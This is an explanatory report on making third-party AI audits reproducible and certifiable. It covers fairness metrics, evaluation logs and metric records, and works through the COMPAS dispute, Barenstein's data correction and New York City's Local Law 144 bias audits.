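# Reproducible and Certifiable Third-Party AI Audits: Logs, Metric Choice and Standard Reports

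## What an AI audit is, and what it means to reproduce or certify one

An AI audit examines an AI system, or the organisation that builds or runs it, against requirements stated in advance. Auditors have examined hiring software for differences in results between men and women, and researchers have audited the recommendation systems of social media platforms. Some developers of the most capable models let outside specialists test those models before release. Regulators, customers and insurers use the findings to judge systems they cannot inspect themselves, so it matters whether anyone else can check the auditor's work.

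People use the word "audit" loosely. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) found it applied to outside tests by journalists, reviews by a company's own staff, and examinations by outsiders with formal access and safeguards against conflicts of interest. The international vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), defines an audit more narrowly as gathering information about something and evaluating that information objectively to determine how far the thing meets requirements defined beforehand.

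Each such requirement is an audit criterion, worded so that the auditor can determine whether it is met. For example, "No group's selection rate falls below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate" is a usable criterion once the parties have specified the groups and the period, but "The system treats applicants fairly" is too vague. Lam and colleagues use such pass-or-fail criteria to distinguish audits from risk assessments, which produce an open-ended list of risks.

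### Who takes part

The developer builds the system and the deployer uses it. For example, an employer that buys software to screen CVs is a deployer. Either can be the auditee, the organisation whose system or practices the auditor examines. An organisation that evaluates its own system is making a self-assessment, even if it follows an outside standard or hires a consultant. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, work by an external body that the provider controls is still "first-party" work, and a customer checking a supplier's product is a second party. A third party is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user. For AI, this means being independent of both the developer and the deployer.

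Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, define a third party differently, as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which might include another department of the same company. Lam and colleagues accept auditors who are paid by the auditee, as is normal in finance, provided there are strict safeguards such as a ban on selling the auditee other services.

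A developer usually knows far more about its system than an outsider can find out, so a self-assessment may well be accurate. Readers must still trust that the developer chose a fair test and reported the full results. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give two reasons for doubt: commercial pressure to approve a release on time, and the shared assumptions of people who work closely together. An independent auditor avoids the conflict of interest but may see too little of the system, so the paper also proposes levels of assurance that state how much confidence an audit supports, given its evidence and access.

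An auditor can test the system directly or check tests that the auditee ran. Lam and colleagues think direct testing guards better against rubber-stamping, but their own procedure has auditors check the auditee's evidence, partly because auditors who ran the tests would have to judge the rigour of their own work.

After the evaluation, a certification body, itself a third party, issues a formal statement that a product, system or organisation meets a standard. If the maker issues such a statement about its own product, ISO/IEC calls it a declaration. Accreditation is formal recognition by an accreditation body that a certification body is competent and impartial. ISO develops many of the standards but issues no certificates, and it notes that accreditation is not compulsory. The regulator enforces legal requirements and may demand evidence that a product meets them. Conformity assessment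 is the procedure for showing this, which some laws leave to the maker and others assign to an outside body.

Financial auditing divides the work similarly. A company prepares its accounts, an outside firm audits them against accounting standards, and investors rely on the firm's opinion without seeing the ledgers. The auditor records its evidence and reasoning in working papers. In the United States, these are governed by *AS 1215*, a rule from the PCAOB, the board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. The papers must be detailed enough for an experienced auditor who had no previous connection to the audit to understand the procedures, their results and the conclusions. They must also show who did the work, who reviewed it and when. AI auditors can apply the same test to their own records, but in 2024 Lam and colleagues still described an industry without agreed standards or official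 certification bodies.

### The numbers in a fairness audit

Many AI audits compare groups of people. Suppose that 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and that a screening system selects 100 of the men and 70 of the women. The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, here 0.50 for men and 0.35 for women. From those two rates come two common metrics:

- The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group: 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70.
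- The demographic-parity gap is the highest group selection rate minus the lowest: 0.50 − 0.35 = 0.15.

The same disparity can look large by the ratio and small by the gap. If the system selected 5 per cent of men and 3.5 per cent of women, the impact ratio would still be 0.70, but the gap would shrink to 0.015.

The equalized-odds gap also takes account of who deserved to be selected. It needs the true-positive rate, the share of qualified applicants whom the system selects, and the false-positive rate, the share of unqualified applicants whom it selects. The metric is the larger of the two differences between groups. Suppose the applicants split as follows:

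| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 120 | 80 |
| Qualified and selected | 90 | 60 |
| True-positive rate | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Unqualified applicants | 80 | 120 |
| Unqualified and selected | 10 | 10 |
| False-positive rate | 0.125 | 0.083 |

The true-positive rates are equal and the false-positive rates differ by 0.042, so the equalized-odds gap is 0.042. This figure is only as reliable as the judgement of who was qualified, which the auditor has to obtain separately. Fairness metrics can also conflict, as they did in the 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a criminal risk score. Computing the metrics is comparatively easy, and *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) lists several free toolkits for it, including IBM's AI Fairness 360 and Microsoft's Fairlearn.

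The best-known threshold for the impact ratio is the US four-fifths rule, from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under this rule, a ratio below 0.80 is evidence of adverse impact on the less-selected group, so the ratio of 0.70 falls short. It is a rule of thumb for enforcement and does not account for sample size. With 200 people in each group, the system would have to select ten more women to reach 0.80. If it selected 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women, the ratio would again be 0.70, but one more woman would be enough to reach the threshold.

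The rule's official standing weakened in 2026, so an auditor who still uses 0.80 now has to give a reason for it. On 9 June the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines "embrace an unconstitutional reading of Title VII", the federal law against employment discrimination. OPM, the federal personnel office, then removed references to them from its regulations. In October Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, had sent a proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review. Liability for disparate impact, meaning neutral practices that fall more heavily on a protected group, would remain even if the guidelines were rescinded, according to Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026).

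### Three tests of an audit

*AI System Evaluations* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's NTIA, argues that audits should at least be able to validate claims about a system's performance and limits. To provide broader assurances, audits should ideally use "replicable, standardized, and transparent methods". Replication can mean any of three things, and an audit may be replicable in one sense but not another.

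Recomputation means running the same code on the same stored data to see whether it gives the same number. It catches arithmetic slips, copying errors and figures that never came from the code. It cannot reveal a fault in the data or in the choice of metric. Suppose the employer in the example leaves 25 rejected women out of the file it gives the auditor. This raises the women's selection rate to 70 out of 175, or 0.40, and the impact ratio to 0.80, and recomputing from the same file will give the same figures.

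*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) studies this kind of manipulation. In its scenario, the auditee holds the full dataset but discloses only a subset, chosen to improve the metric the auditor will compute. The auditor can calculate correctly and still be wrong about the system. Only a supervisory authority with the full data can compute the true figure in this scenario.

A re-run repeats the whole audit procedure on the same version of the system. It shows whether the result depended on chance, an unrecorded setting or an undocumented step by the auditor. But a flawed procedure will tend to give the same flawed answer again. *From Subjective Judgments to Auditable Standards* (2026) tested AI models as judges of website redundancy and found outputs that were stable over repeated runs but did not qualify as measurements of website quality. Its procedure fixed the model's inputs and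 kept the evidence so that another researcher could inspect each step, but the paper says this does not establish that the model is unbiased or correct.

In a second audit, a new auditor answers the same question with different data or a different method. This is the only one of the three tests that can expose a poor sample or a badly chosen metric, but its result can be hard to interpret. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) set out to repeat earlier studies that used automated accounts posing as users to test which actions changed the videos TikTok recommended.

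Researchers trying to reproduce earlier audits of TikTok could not recompute the results, because the original researchers had not released the videos their accounts had encountered. One set of published code lacked essential parts, and the link to another did not work. The new team also could not re-run the audits on the same system, because TikTok had changed. They instead rebuilt the audit, which took about nine person-months, and found that watching a video influenced recommendations most, whereas the earlier studies had found that following a creator did.

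The platform's algorithm or its content may have changed, and without the original videos there is no way to tell which. A third possible explanation is that the recommendation system never took the new audit's likes and follows into account, since most of them were missing from the account data that Mosnar and colleagues requested from TikTok. The choice of metric also mattered. Accounts in different countries saw far less similar feeds than accounts in the same country by a strict measure of overlap in video hashtags. The gap was much smaller under a looser measure, with around 65 per cent similarity between countries and 80 to 90 per cent within the same country.

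### What a checker needs

All three tests depend on what the first auditor kept. A complete audit file has seven parts:

- The criteria, with their thresholds, dated before testing began.
- The metric record, a dated note of which metrics the auditor considered, which one they chose, who chose it, why, and with what threshold. It is easy to neglect: in *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (2025), practitioners evaluated various fairness metrics but did not log them.
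- The data and the system version, including how the auditor obtained the sample and what anyone removed from it.
- The code and settings, down to the numerical precision and hardware. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) asks auditors to declare these before scoring.
- The evaluation log, the stored record of the test run, with its inputs, outputs, scores and errors.
- The working papers, which connect the evidence to the conclusions.
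- The report. Brundage and colleagues want a standard structure covering scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations.

A checker can trace the impact ratio of 0.70 back to the employer's records. The report gives the figure and refers to a page of the working papers. That page shows the division, 0.35 by 0.50, and identifies the script and the run that produced the two rates. The evaluation log for that run holds 400 decisions, each with an applicant number, a recorded sex and an outcome, and counting them gives 100 men and 70 women selected. Finally, the checker confirms that 200 men and 200 women applied, using the employer's own application records, which are outside the audit file. This step would reveal the 25 missing women, because the employer's records would show 200 women and the log only 175. Financial auditors have a similar duty under the version of PCAOB's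 *AS 1215* that takes effect on 15 December 2026, which requires their files to demonstrate that the underlying accounting records agree with the financial statements.

Software can do some of this tracing. In *RECLAIM* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can reproduce machine-learning papers, a language model traces every reported number to the run that produced it. If the evidence does not settle a claim, the model recomputes the metric from the saved outputs. Human graders scored the same 396 runs without seeing the model's scores. The model agreed with them on which results were reproduced at an F1 of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement.

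The trace fails if someone can alter the log afterwards. *ReproBridge* (2026), a study of reproducibility in machine-learning research, describes a submission with genuine scores in which someone had changed a "fail" to a "pass" in the audit records and backdated the files. In another case, the logged time for a step was 206 seconds, a projection from a partial run that was recorded as a measurement, when the step had taken about 32.5 seconds. The evaluation log therefore needs to be protected from the time of the run onward, preferably in a form that the auditee cannot edit.

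Certifiers depend on the file even more than other checkers do. ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, processes and services, requires someone who took no part in the evaluation to review all its information and results (European Accreditation, *Question 37.6 Independency of reviewer*, 2019). People outside the evaluation must also make the certification decision (clause quoted in European Accreditation, 2021). The reviewer and the decision-makers were not there when the auditor ran the tests, so they have to judge from what the auditor wrote down.

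Here, an audit is certification-ready if an outside body could reach a decision from the audit file without redoing the work. Such an audit may still use poor criteria. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory (2026)* discusses audits of forensic DNA software that satisfy a standard but still fall short. The decision may also be unfavourable. If the criterion is an impact ratio of at least 0.80 and a complete file shows 0.70, the certifier can refuse the certificate straight away. The certifier cannot properly decide either way if the file does not show where the 400 applications came from.

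## The COMPAS risk score: two audits of the same data with different metrics

COMPAS is a commercial score that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), calculates it from a questionnaire and administrative records. In May 2016 the US news organisation ProPublica reported that the score was biased against Black defendants, and its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explained the analysis. Northpointe analysed the same data and concluded that the score was not biased.

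ProPublica was a third party and Northpointe was assessing its own product, but they agreed on most of the numbers. They disagreed about which numbers measured bias, and recomputing them could not settle that.

### What ProPublica measured

ProPublica used Florida's strong open-records laws to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014. It kept only the 11,757 people scored before trial, because the county used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release at that stage. The journalists collected criminal records up to 1 April 2016 and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, they found a matching error rate of 3.75 per cent.

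The results depend on two definitions. A person counted as reoffending if they were arrested for a new crime within two years, a period taken from Northpointe's guide for practitioners. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. ProPublica combined medium and high into one "higher risk" category because, according to the guide, supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones.

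| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False-positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False-negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Precision | 63.0% | 59.1% |

The false-positive rate, here the share of non-reoffenders who received a higher score, was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The false-negative rate, the share of reoffenders who received a low score, was much higher for white defendants. ProPublica also used a statistical model to adjust for prior crimes, later reoffending, age and sex, and found that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than white defendants to receive a higher score.

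### Northpointe's reply

Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* argues that these error rates ignore a difference in base rates, meaning the share of each group that reoffends. Northpointe preferred predictive parity, which requires that, among people with a higher score, the same share of each group goes on to reoffend. This share is the precision, or positive predictive value (PPV), in the last row of the table. It was 63 per cent for Black defendants and 59 per cent for white defendants, a small difference that did not suggest that the score overstated the risk of Black defendants. Northpointe also complained that ProPublica had left out overall accuracy, which was 64 per cent for Black defendants and 67 per cent for white defendants, as the table shows.

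ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* also answers the company's other objections. Northpointe said that counting medium scores as higher risk inflated the false-positive rate. ProPublica had already tried counting only high scores, and the disparity grew. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 16 per cent of Black defendants had a high score, against 5 per cent of white defendants. Northpointe also identified an error in the data for one of the statistical models, which ProPublica conceded, but it affected only four of 10,985 defendants.

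One of ProPublica's answers was weaker because it misread the likelihood ratio, which measures how much a higher score raises the odds that someone will reoffend. The ratio was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants, and ProPublica took this to mean that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. But in its own table, 59 per cent of white defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63 per cent of Black defendants, because the white group had a lower base rate of reoffending.

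### Why both sides could be right

The two criteria are linked by arithmetic. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The number who reoffend is pN, and the score correctly flags a share of them equal to the true-positive rate (TPR). For every person it flags correctly, it flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people wrongly. Dividing the wrongly flagged people by the (1 − p)N who do not reoffend gives the false-positive rate:

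FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this equation to explain the COMPAS dispute. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they cannot also have the same false-positive and true-positive rates, unless the score makes no false positives at all or catches nobody. Suppose that a score has a PPV of 0.6 and a TPR of 0.6 in two groups of 1,000 people:

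| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged correctly | 300 | 180 |
| Flagged wrongly | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False-positive rate | 40% | 17% |

The score has the same positive predictive value (PPV) in both groups and flags the same share of reoffenders, but people in group A who do not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in group B. Lowering group A's false-positive rate to 17 per cent while keeping its PPV at 0.6 would mean flagging only about 26 per cent of the group's reoffenders.

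In the Broward County data, the base rate was 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. With equal PPV and TPR, that difference alone would make the false-positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS flagged 72 per cent of Black reoffenders and 52 per cent of white reoffenders. The base rates are open to question because they count arrests and so depend partly on whom the police arrest.

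Other criteria conflict in similar ways. Flores and colleagues had defended COMPAS as calibrated, meaning that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whatever their group. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that calibration is incompatible with giving both groups the same average score among reoffenders and the same average score among non-reoffenders. Chouldechova found that COMPAS was approximately calibrated and that its error rates differed by race at every cut-off that satisfied predictive parity.

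The choice between the metrics therefore depends on what the score is used for. Chouldechova considers a simple policy in which everyone above the cut-off gets a harsher penalty. Among people who do not reoffend, the gap between the groups' average penalties equals the difference in their false-positive rates multiplied by the difference between the harsher and lighter penalties. With ProPublica's rates and a harsher penalty that is 100 days longer, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about 21 days more on average than white defendants who would not have. This is a strong reason to look at false positives when a high score can keep someone in jail. If a high score brings extra support instead, the people harmed are those who wrongly get a low score. Precision is more relevant to a judge who wants to know how far to trust a high score.

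### The error that both sides missed

Three years later, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found a mistake in the file behind both sets of figures. ProPublica meant to include only people it could follow for two years. Its records ended on 1 April 2016, so the file should have excluded anyone scored after 1 April 2014. But ProPublica removed these later defendants only if they had not reoffended.

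This left 998 people in the file who should not have been there, all of them reoffenders. The file contained 3,251 people who had reoffended within two years, 44.3 per cent more than the correct figure of 2,253. Removing the extra people changes some results and leaves others alone:

| | ProPublica's file | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 7,214 | 6,216 |
| Two-year reoffending rate | 45.1% | 36.2% |
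| Precision, Black defendants | 63% | 55% |
| Precision, white defendants | 59% | 49% |
| False-positive rate, Black defendants | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| False-positive rate, white defendants | 23.5% | 23.5% |

ProPublica's main finding held after the correction. The mistake did not affect the false-positive rate, which is calculated only from people who did not reoffend. The false-negative rate barely changed, because the extra reoffenders had much the same scores as the others. Precision, Northpointe's preferred metric, changed more. The gap between the groups widened from about four percentage points to about six, and roughly half of the white defendants with a higher score had not reoffended. The metrics still conflicted because the base rates still differed, at 43 per cent for Black defendants and 30 per cent for white defendants.

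Northpointe had missed the mistake when it critiqued ProPublica's analysis, as had Flores and colleagues. Rerunning ProPublica's code on the same file would not have exposed it, because the result would have been 45.1 per cent every time. Barenstein found it by plotting the number of defendants by COMPAS screening date, which showed that after April 2014 the data included only reoffenders. He could do this only because ProPublica had published individual records with their dates along with its calculations, and not just a table of error rates.

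### Choosing the result by choosing the analysis

Both sides of the COMPAS dispute said openly which metrics they preferred. But an auditee can instead calculate several metrics and publish only the most flattering. *Measuring the right thing* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2025) compares this kind of problem to greenwashing, in which a company reports only the environmental measures on which it does well.

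Publishing every metric would prevent the omission, but someone would still have to decide whether the system was acceptable when the metrics disagreed. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp give the example of lending. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, equalising loan approval rates could harm a disadvantaged group, because some of its members received loans they could not afford and defaulted. Equalising false-positive rates avoided that disparity in defaults. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp propose first deciding what fairness should mean in the setting, then finding a metric that captures it.

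Auditors who name their metric can still calculate it in many ways. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) used a single metric, the equalized-odds gap between racial groups, and varied how they calculated it. Their models used US census data to predict whether people on low incomes had public health insurance. They combined nine design decisions to produce 61,440 versions of the model. They then evaluated each version in 28 ways, using two methods of grouping people by race, two ways of handling small groups and seven test populations. This type of study is called a multiverse analysis.

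For 94.51 per cent of the models, the highest and lowest of the 28 scores were at least 0.9 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 (a large disparity) under the standard evaluation and 0 (no disparity) under another, although the model and its predictions were the same in both.

An auditor can change the measured gap between groups by merging some of them. Suppose a system wrongly flags 100 of 1,000 people in the majority group, 90 of 900 in a second group and 40 of 100 in a third. The false-positive rates are 10, 10 and 40 per cent, a gap of 30 points. If the auditor merges the two smaller groups, their combined rate is 130 out of 1,000, or 13 per cent, and the gap falls to 3 points.

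Some of the 28 evaluations were less reasonable than others. For example, Simson and colleagues included dropping small racial groups because researchers do it in practice, but they strongly discourage it. They also studied only one task. So the spread of 0.9 shows how much someone could change the score by choosing a different evaluation, and careful auditors would probably disagree by less.

Reasonable choices can still overturn a conclusion. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) used AI agents to reanalyse ten empirical papers under different specifications. Some papers held up much better than others, but whenever a specification overturned a conclusion, a separate validation step had rated that specification valid. The reanalyses were not fairness audits, but auditors face similar choices. AI also greatly reduces the labour of trying different specifications. An earlier study of how finance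 researchers disagree took 164 teams and about 27 person-years. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) warns that when experiments are easy to run, researchers are tempted to try many specifications, and readers will not see the ones they dropped.

A report can also mislead by giving too little detail. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) describes systems that look acceptable by race and by sex separately but harm a subgroup defined by both. It also points out that a fairness gap can shrink because the system has become worse for everyone. Reporting each group's rates along with the gap would reveal this.

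### What a metric record should contain

A metric record lets a checker see which of these choices the auditor made, and when. It needs nine fields. ProPublica's 2016 account was unusually open and would fill in most of them, though not all:

| Field | What to record | ProPublica's published method |
|---|---|---|
| Harm at issue | Who could be hurt, and by which kind of error | Black defendants wrongly labelled higher risk |
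| Candidates considered | Every metric calculated or discussed | Error rates, precision, likelihood ratios and several statistical models |
| Choice and reason | The main metric and why it fits the harm | Error rates, with little argument for preferring them to precision |
| Threshold | The value that separates a pass from a fail | None for the disparity |
| Groups | Categories, their source and any merging | The sheriff's race categories; error tables for Black and white defendants |
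| Exclusions | Who was left out, and under what rule | People with under two years of data, a rule applied wrongly |
| Date fixed | When the choices became final | Not given |
| Who decided | The people responsible and whom they consulted | The journalists; no individual named for each choice |
| Later changes | What changed, when and why | One data error acknowledged in the reply to Northpointe |

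Identifying the harm first narrows the choice of metric. *KAISEN* (2026), a framework for auditing clinical risk models, starts from the error that harms patients most. For a sepsis warning system, that error is a missed case, so the priority is an equal missed-case rate across groups, measured at a fixed alarm rate. The alarm rate is fixed because a hospital could otherwise reduce missed cases simply by sounding more alarms. Where the law sets the metric, as New York City's hiring law does, the auditor can cite the law as the reason for using it.

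*Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) asks auditors to set the acceptable margin before they look at the results, explain why that margin matters in practice and allow for an inconclusive verdict. Without that third option, an auditor may report a pass or a fail that the sample is too small to support.

The exclusions field should state the actual rule, precisely enough for someone else to apply it. ProPublica intended to include defendants with at least two years of follow-up, but its code kept anyone followed for two years or anyone who reoffended within two years. A reader has a fair chance of spotting the problem if the field states the rule as the code applied it. For tests of language models, the template in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* also requires a rule for refused or malformed answers, since researchers can easily adjust that rule afterwards to improve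 a result.

The metric can also depend on who chooses it. In *I think this is fair* (2025), researchers asked stakeholders to choose fairness metrics and thresholds. Of the 26 who concentrated on fair outcomes, only six used the same metric for every feature they examined, although AI experts often do so. If the record names only the auditor's data scientist as choosing the metric, a certifier can see that nobody consulted the people affected.

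A date is useful only if others can verify it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format for reporting AI evaluations that includes whether a public or timestamped plan existed before anyone built the evaluation. Similarly, *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes an audit procedure for insurers in which the auditor selects and documents the fairness criterion during setup, then applies a decision rule specified in advance. For tests of dangerous capabilities, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) suggests that AI developers publicly register examples of results that would signal a substantial increase in risk.

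### Harms that nobody planned to measure

Setting the metrics in advance could make an auditor less likely to notice other problems. This objection is serious because many harms have come as a surprise. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp mention a healthcare algorithm, in use since at least 2013, that gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally ill white patients, so Black patients were offered less help. Researchers exposed the bias only in 2019.

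No audit plan included Barenstein's plot, and a plan limited to race would also have missed ProPublica's finding that 47.5 per cent of women rated high risk by COMPAS reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2 per cent of men. A high score therefore overstated women's risk relative to men's. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) used the same public data to compare Hispanic and non-Hispanic defendants, and reported evidence of disparate impact on the Hispanic group.

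A metric record can allow such work if the auditor labels it. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* provides a template that separates confirmatory analyses, which test a stated hypothesis, from exploratory ones, which look for new hypotheses. The label helps readers judge how much weight to give a result. If an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons where no real difference exists, and each has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent.

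An exploratory finding can then be properly tested. *Same Model, Different People*, a study of how numerical settings affect fairness audits, labels each analysis as prespecified, planned before a later stage, or post hoc. A post hoc analysis of the first models showed which verdicts tended to change. The study then fixed a rule for identifying such verdicts and applied it to another model that had not yet been scored.

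The record has to list every extra analysis, because labels do not help if the auditor runs ten and reports one. The evaluation log should let a checker confirm that the list is complete. The auditor also needs a rule for how unplanned results affect the verdict, and it would be reasonable to treat favorable and unfavorable results differently. If an added analysis suggests a serious harm, the auditor should report it and test for it on new data, even when the system has met every criterion. But passing an added analysis should not turn a failed criterion into a pass.

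## New York City's hiring law: a metric set by rule and a public summary

New York City sets the fairness metric that auditors of hiring software must use. Local Law 144, enacted in 2021 and enforced since 5 July 2023, bars employers and employment agencies from using certain automated tools unless an independent auditor has carried out a "bias audit" within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes New York as the first jurisdiction in the world to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and enforces them.

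A fixed metric prevents disputes like the one over COMPAS and makes audits easier to compare. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, could combine 116 audits by 11 auditors into one dataset because nearly all reported the same few statistics for the same groups.

Standard calculations are also easier to automate, which should make them cheaper. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software they built to make it easier for employers to comply with the law. They work for Eticas, an auditing company with a commercial interest in such software, but they also report problems with the law's metrics and the reliability of the data.

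### Which tools and which auditors

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a prediction or classification, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation to interview someone. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits that phrase to three situations:

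- The employer relies on the tool's output alone.
- The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

The law covers the use of automated tools for early screening, even if people make the final decision. It does not cover searching a database of CVs for people to invite to apply, because they are not yet applicants, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions.

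Coverage therefore depends on how an employer uses a tool as well as on what the tool does. Suppose two employers buy the same scoring software. The first gives the score half the weight in its decision and splits the rest equally between an interview and a written test. The second gives the score 30 per cent, the interview 40 per cent and the test 30 per cent. Only the first needs an audit, unless the second uses the score to overrule its other evidence. Applicants cannot see these weights, and each employer decides for itself whether the law applies.

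The auditor must be capable of objective and impartial judgement. The rule disqualifies anyone who has ever helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. It also disqualifies anyone who, at any point during the audit, has an employment relationship with the employer or the vendor, or a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The auditor must therefore be independent of both the developer and the deployer, which is a stricter requirement than Kim and colleagues' definition of a third party.

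The rule is looser in other ways. It does not expressly ban auditors from selling the auditee other services, a safeguard that Lam and colleagues want. The city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them, so there is nothing like accreditation. A vendor may commission the audit of its own tool and coordinate the data, but the employer must still make sure that an audit took place.

### How auditors compute the ratios

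If a tool selects candidates or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. If a tool gives scores, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates the share of each group that scored above it, which the rule calls the scoring rate. A group's impact ratio is then its scoring rate divided by the highest group's scoring rate.

The auditor does this three times: by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The groups are the ones that US employers already use in their workforce reports to the federal government. One of DCWP's own examples involves a tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Four of its 14 combined groups show how widely the ratios can vary:

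| Group | Applicants | Share above the median | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic or Latino men | 16 | 75% | 1.00 |
| White women | 20 | 40% | 0.53 |
| White men | 20 | 35% | 0.47 |
| Asian women | 12 | 25% | 0.33 |

Three of these ratios are far below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The employer could publish the table and keep using the tool without breaching this law. DCWP confirms that the law requires no specific action in response to an audit's results, although federal, state and city anti-discrimination laws still apply.

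The auditor therefore has no criterion for judging whether the tool is fair. A tool cannot fail the audit, though a regulator can find that an employer failed to get one or left something out of the summary. Some auditors have added their own verdicts. Gerchick and colleagues describe one that declared that tools had "passed" various standards, even when the sex or race of the vast majority of applicants was unknown. They found no published audit in which that firm had recorded a failure.

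The median is also a questionable cutoff for comparing scores, because an audit that uses it can miss disparities among the highest scorers. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and that 50 of each score above the median, giving an impact ratio of 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and 16 of them are men, the selection rate is 16 per cent for men and 4 per cent for women, a ratio of 0.25.

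Filippi and colleagues criticised the law's score metrics in a 2023 paper and proposed alternatives. According to Gerchick and colleagues, these alternatives work better with differently shaped distributions and take more account of cut-off scores. Gerchick and colleagues want auditors to measure disparities at every point in the distribution, because employers set different cut-offs.

An auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, but must justify the omission and still publish the group's size and its selection or scoring rate. A reader can then work out the missing ratio. The exception addresses the problem that a ratio for a handful of people is mostly noise, but the noise depends on the number of people in the group rather than their share of the data.

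The city's two examples show that a group's share of the applicants is not always a good guide to whether its ratio is reliable. In the first, a tool screens the CVs of 2,571 people, and the only ratio below 0.80 is 0.79, for Native American or Alaska Native women. These 17 women are 0.7 per cent of the total, so the auditor may omit their ratio. That is defensible, because selecting one more of them would have raised it to 0.90. In the second example, which scores culture fit, the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men are 2.4 per cent of the applicants, so the auditor must include their ratio, even though one man changes the group's scoring rate by 25 percentage points.

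### Which data the auditor may use

An audit normally has to use historical data, meaning records from the tool's actual use on candidates. These records may come from several employers. An employer can rely on such a pooled audit if it gave its own records to the auditor or has never used the tool before. The rules set no minimum share for the employer's own records, and the employers need not have been hiring for the same kind of job.

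Pooling can hide disparities that run in opposite directions. Suppose two employers contribute equal amounts of data:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Employer B | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Pooled data | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.00 |

Both employers could publish a ratio of 1.00. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) argues that auditors should also measure adverse impact for each position, as existing employment standards do. It notes that measuring by position may contradict the city's guidance, which appears to merge data across jobs and employers.

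The auditor also has some choice over the period the data covers. DCWP does not require historical data to come from particular dates or regions, though it expects the audit to explain any limits. Some of the 2024 reports that Gerchick and colleagues examined appeared to cover the same period as the 2023 reports on the same tools. An employer can therefore have a new audit every year without learning anything about the tool's recent decisions.

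The auditor may use test data only if there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, so an employer with three years of sufficient records cannot use it. DCWP has not defined statistical significance for this purpose. Its only requirement for test data is that the summary explain why the auditor used it and where it came from.

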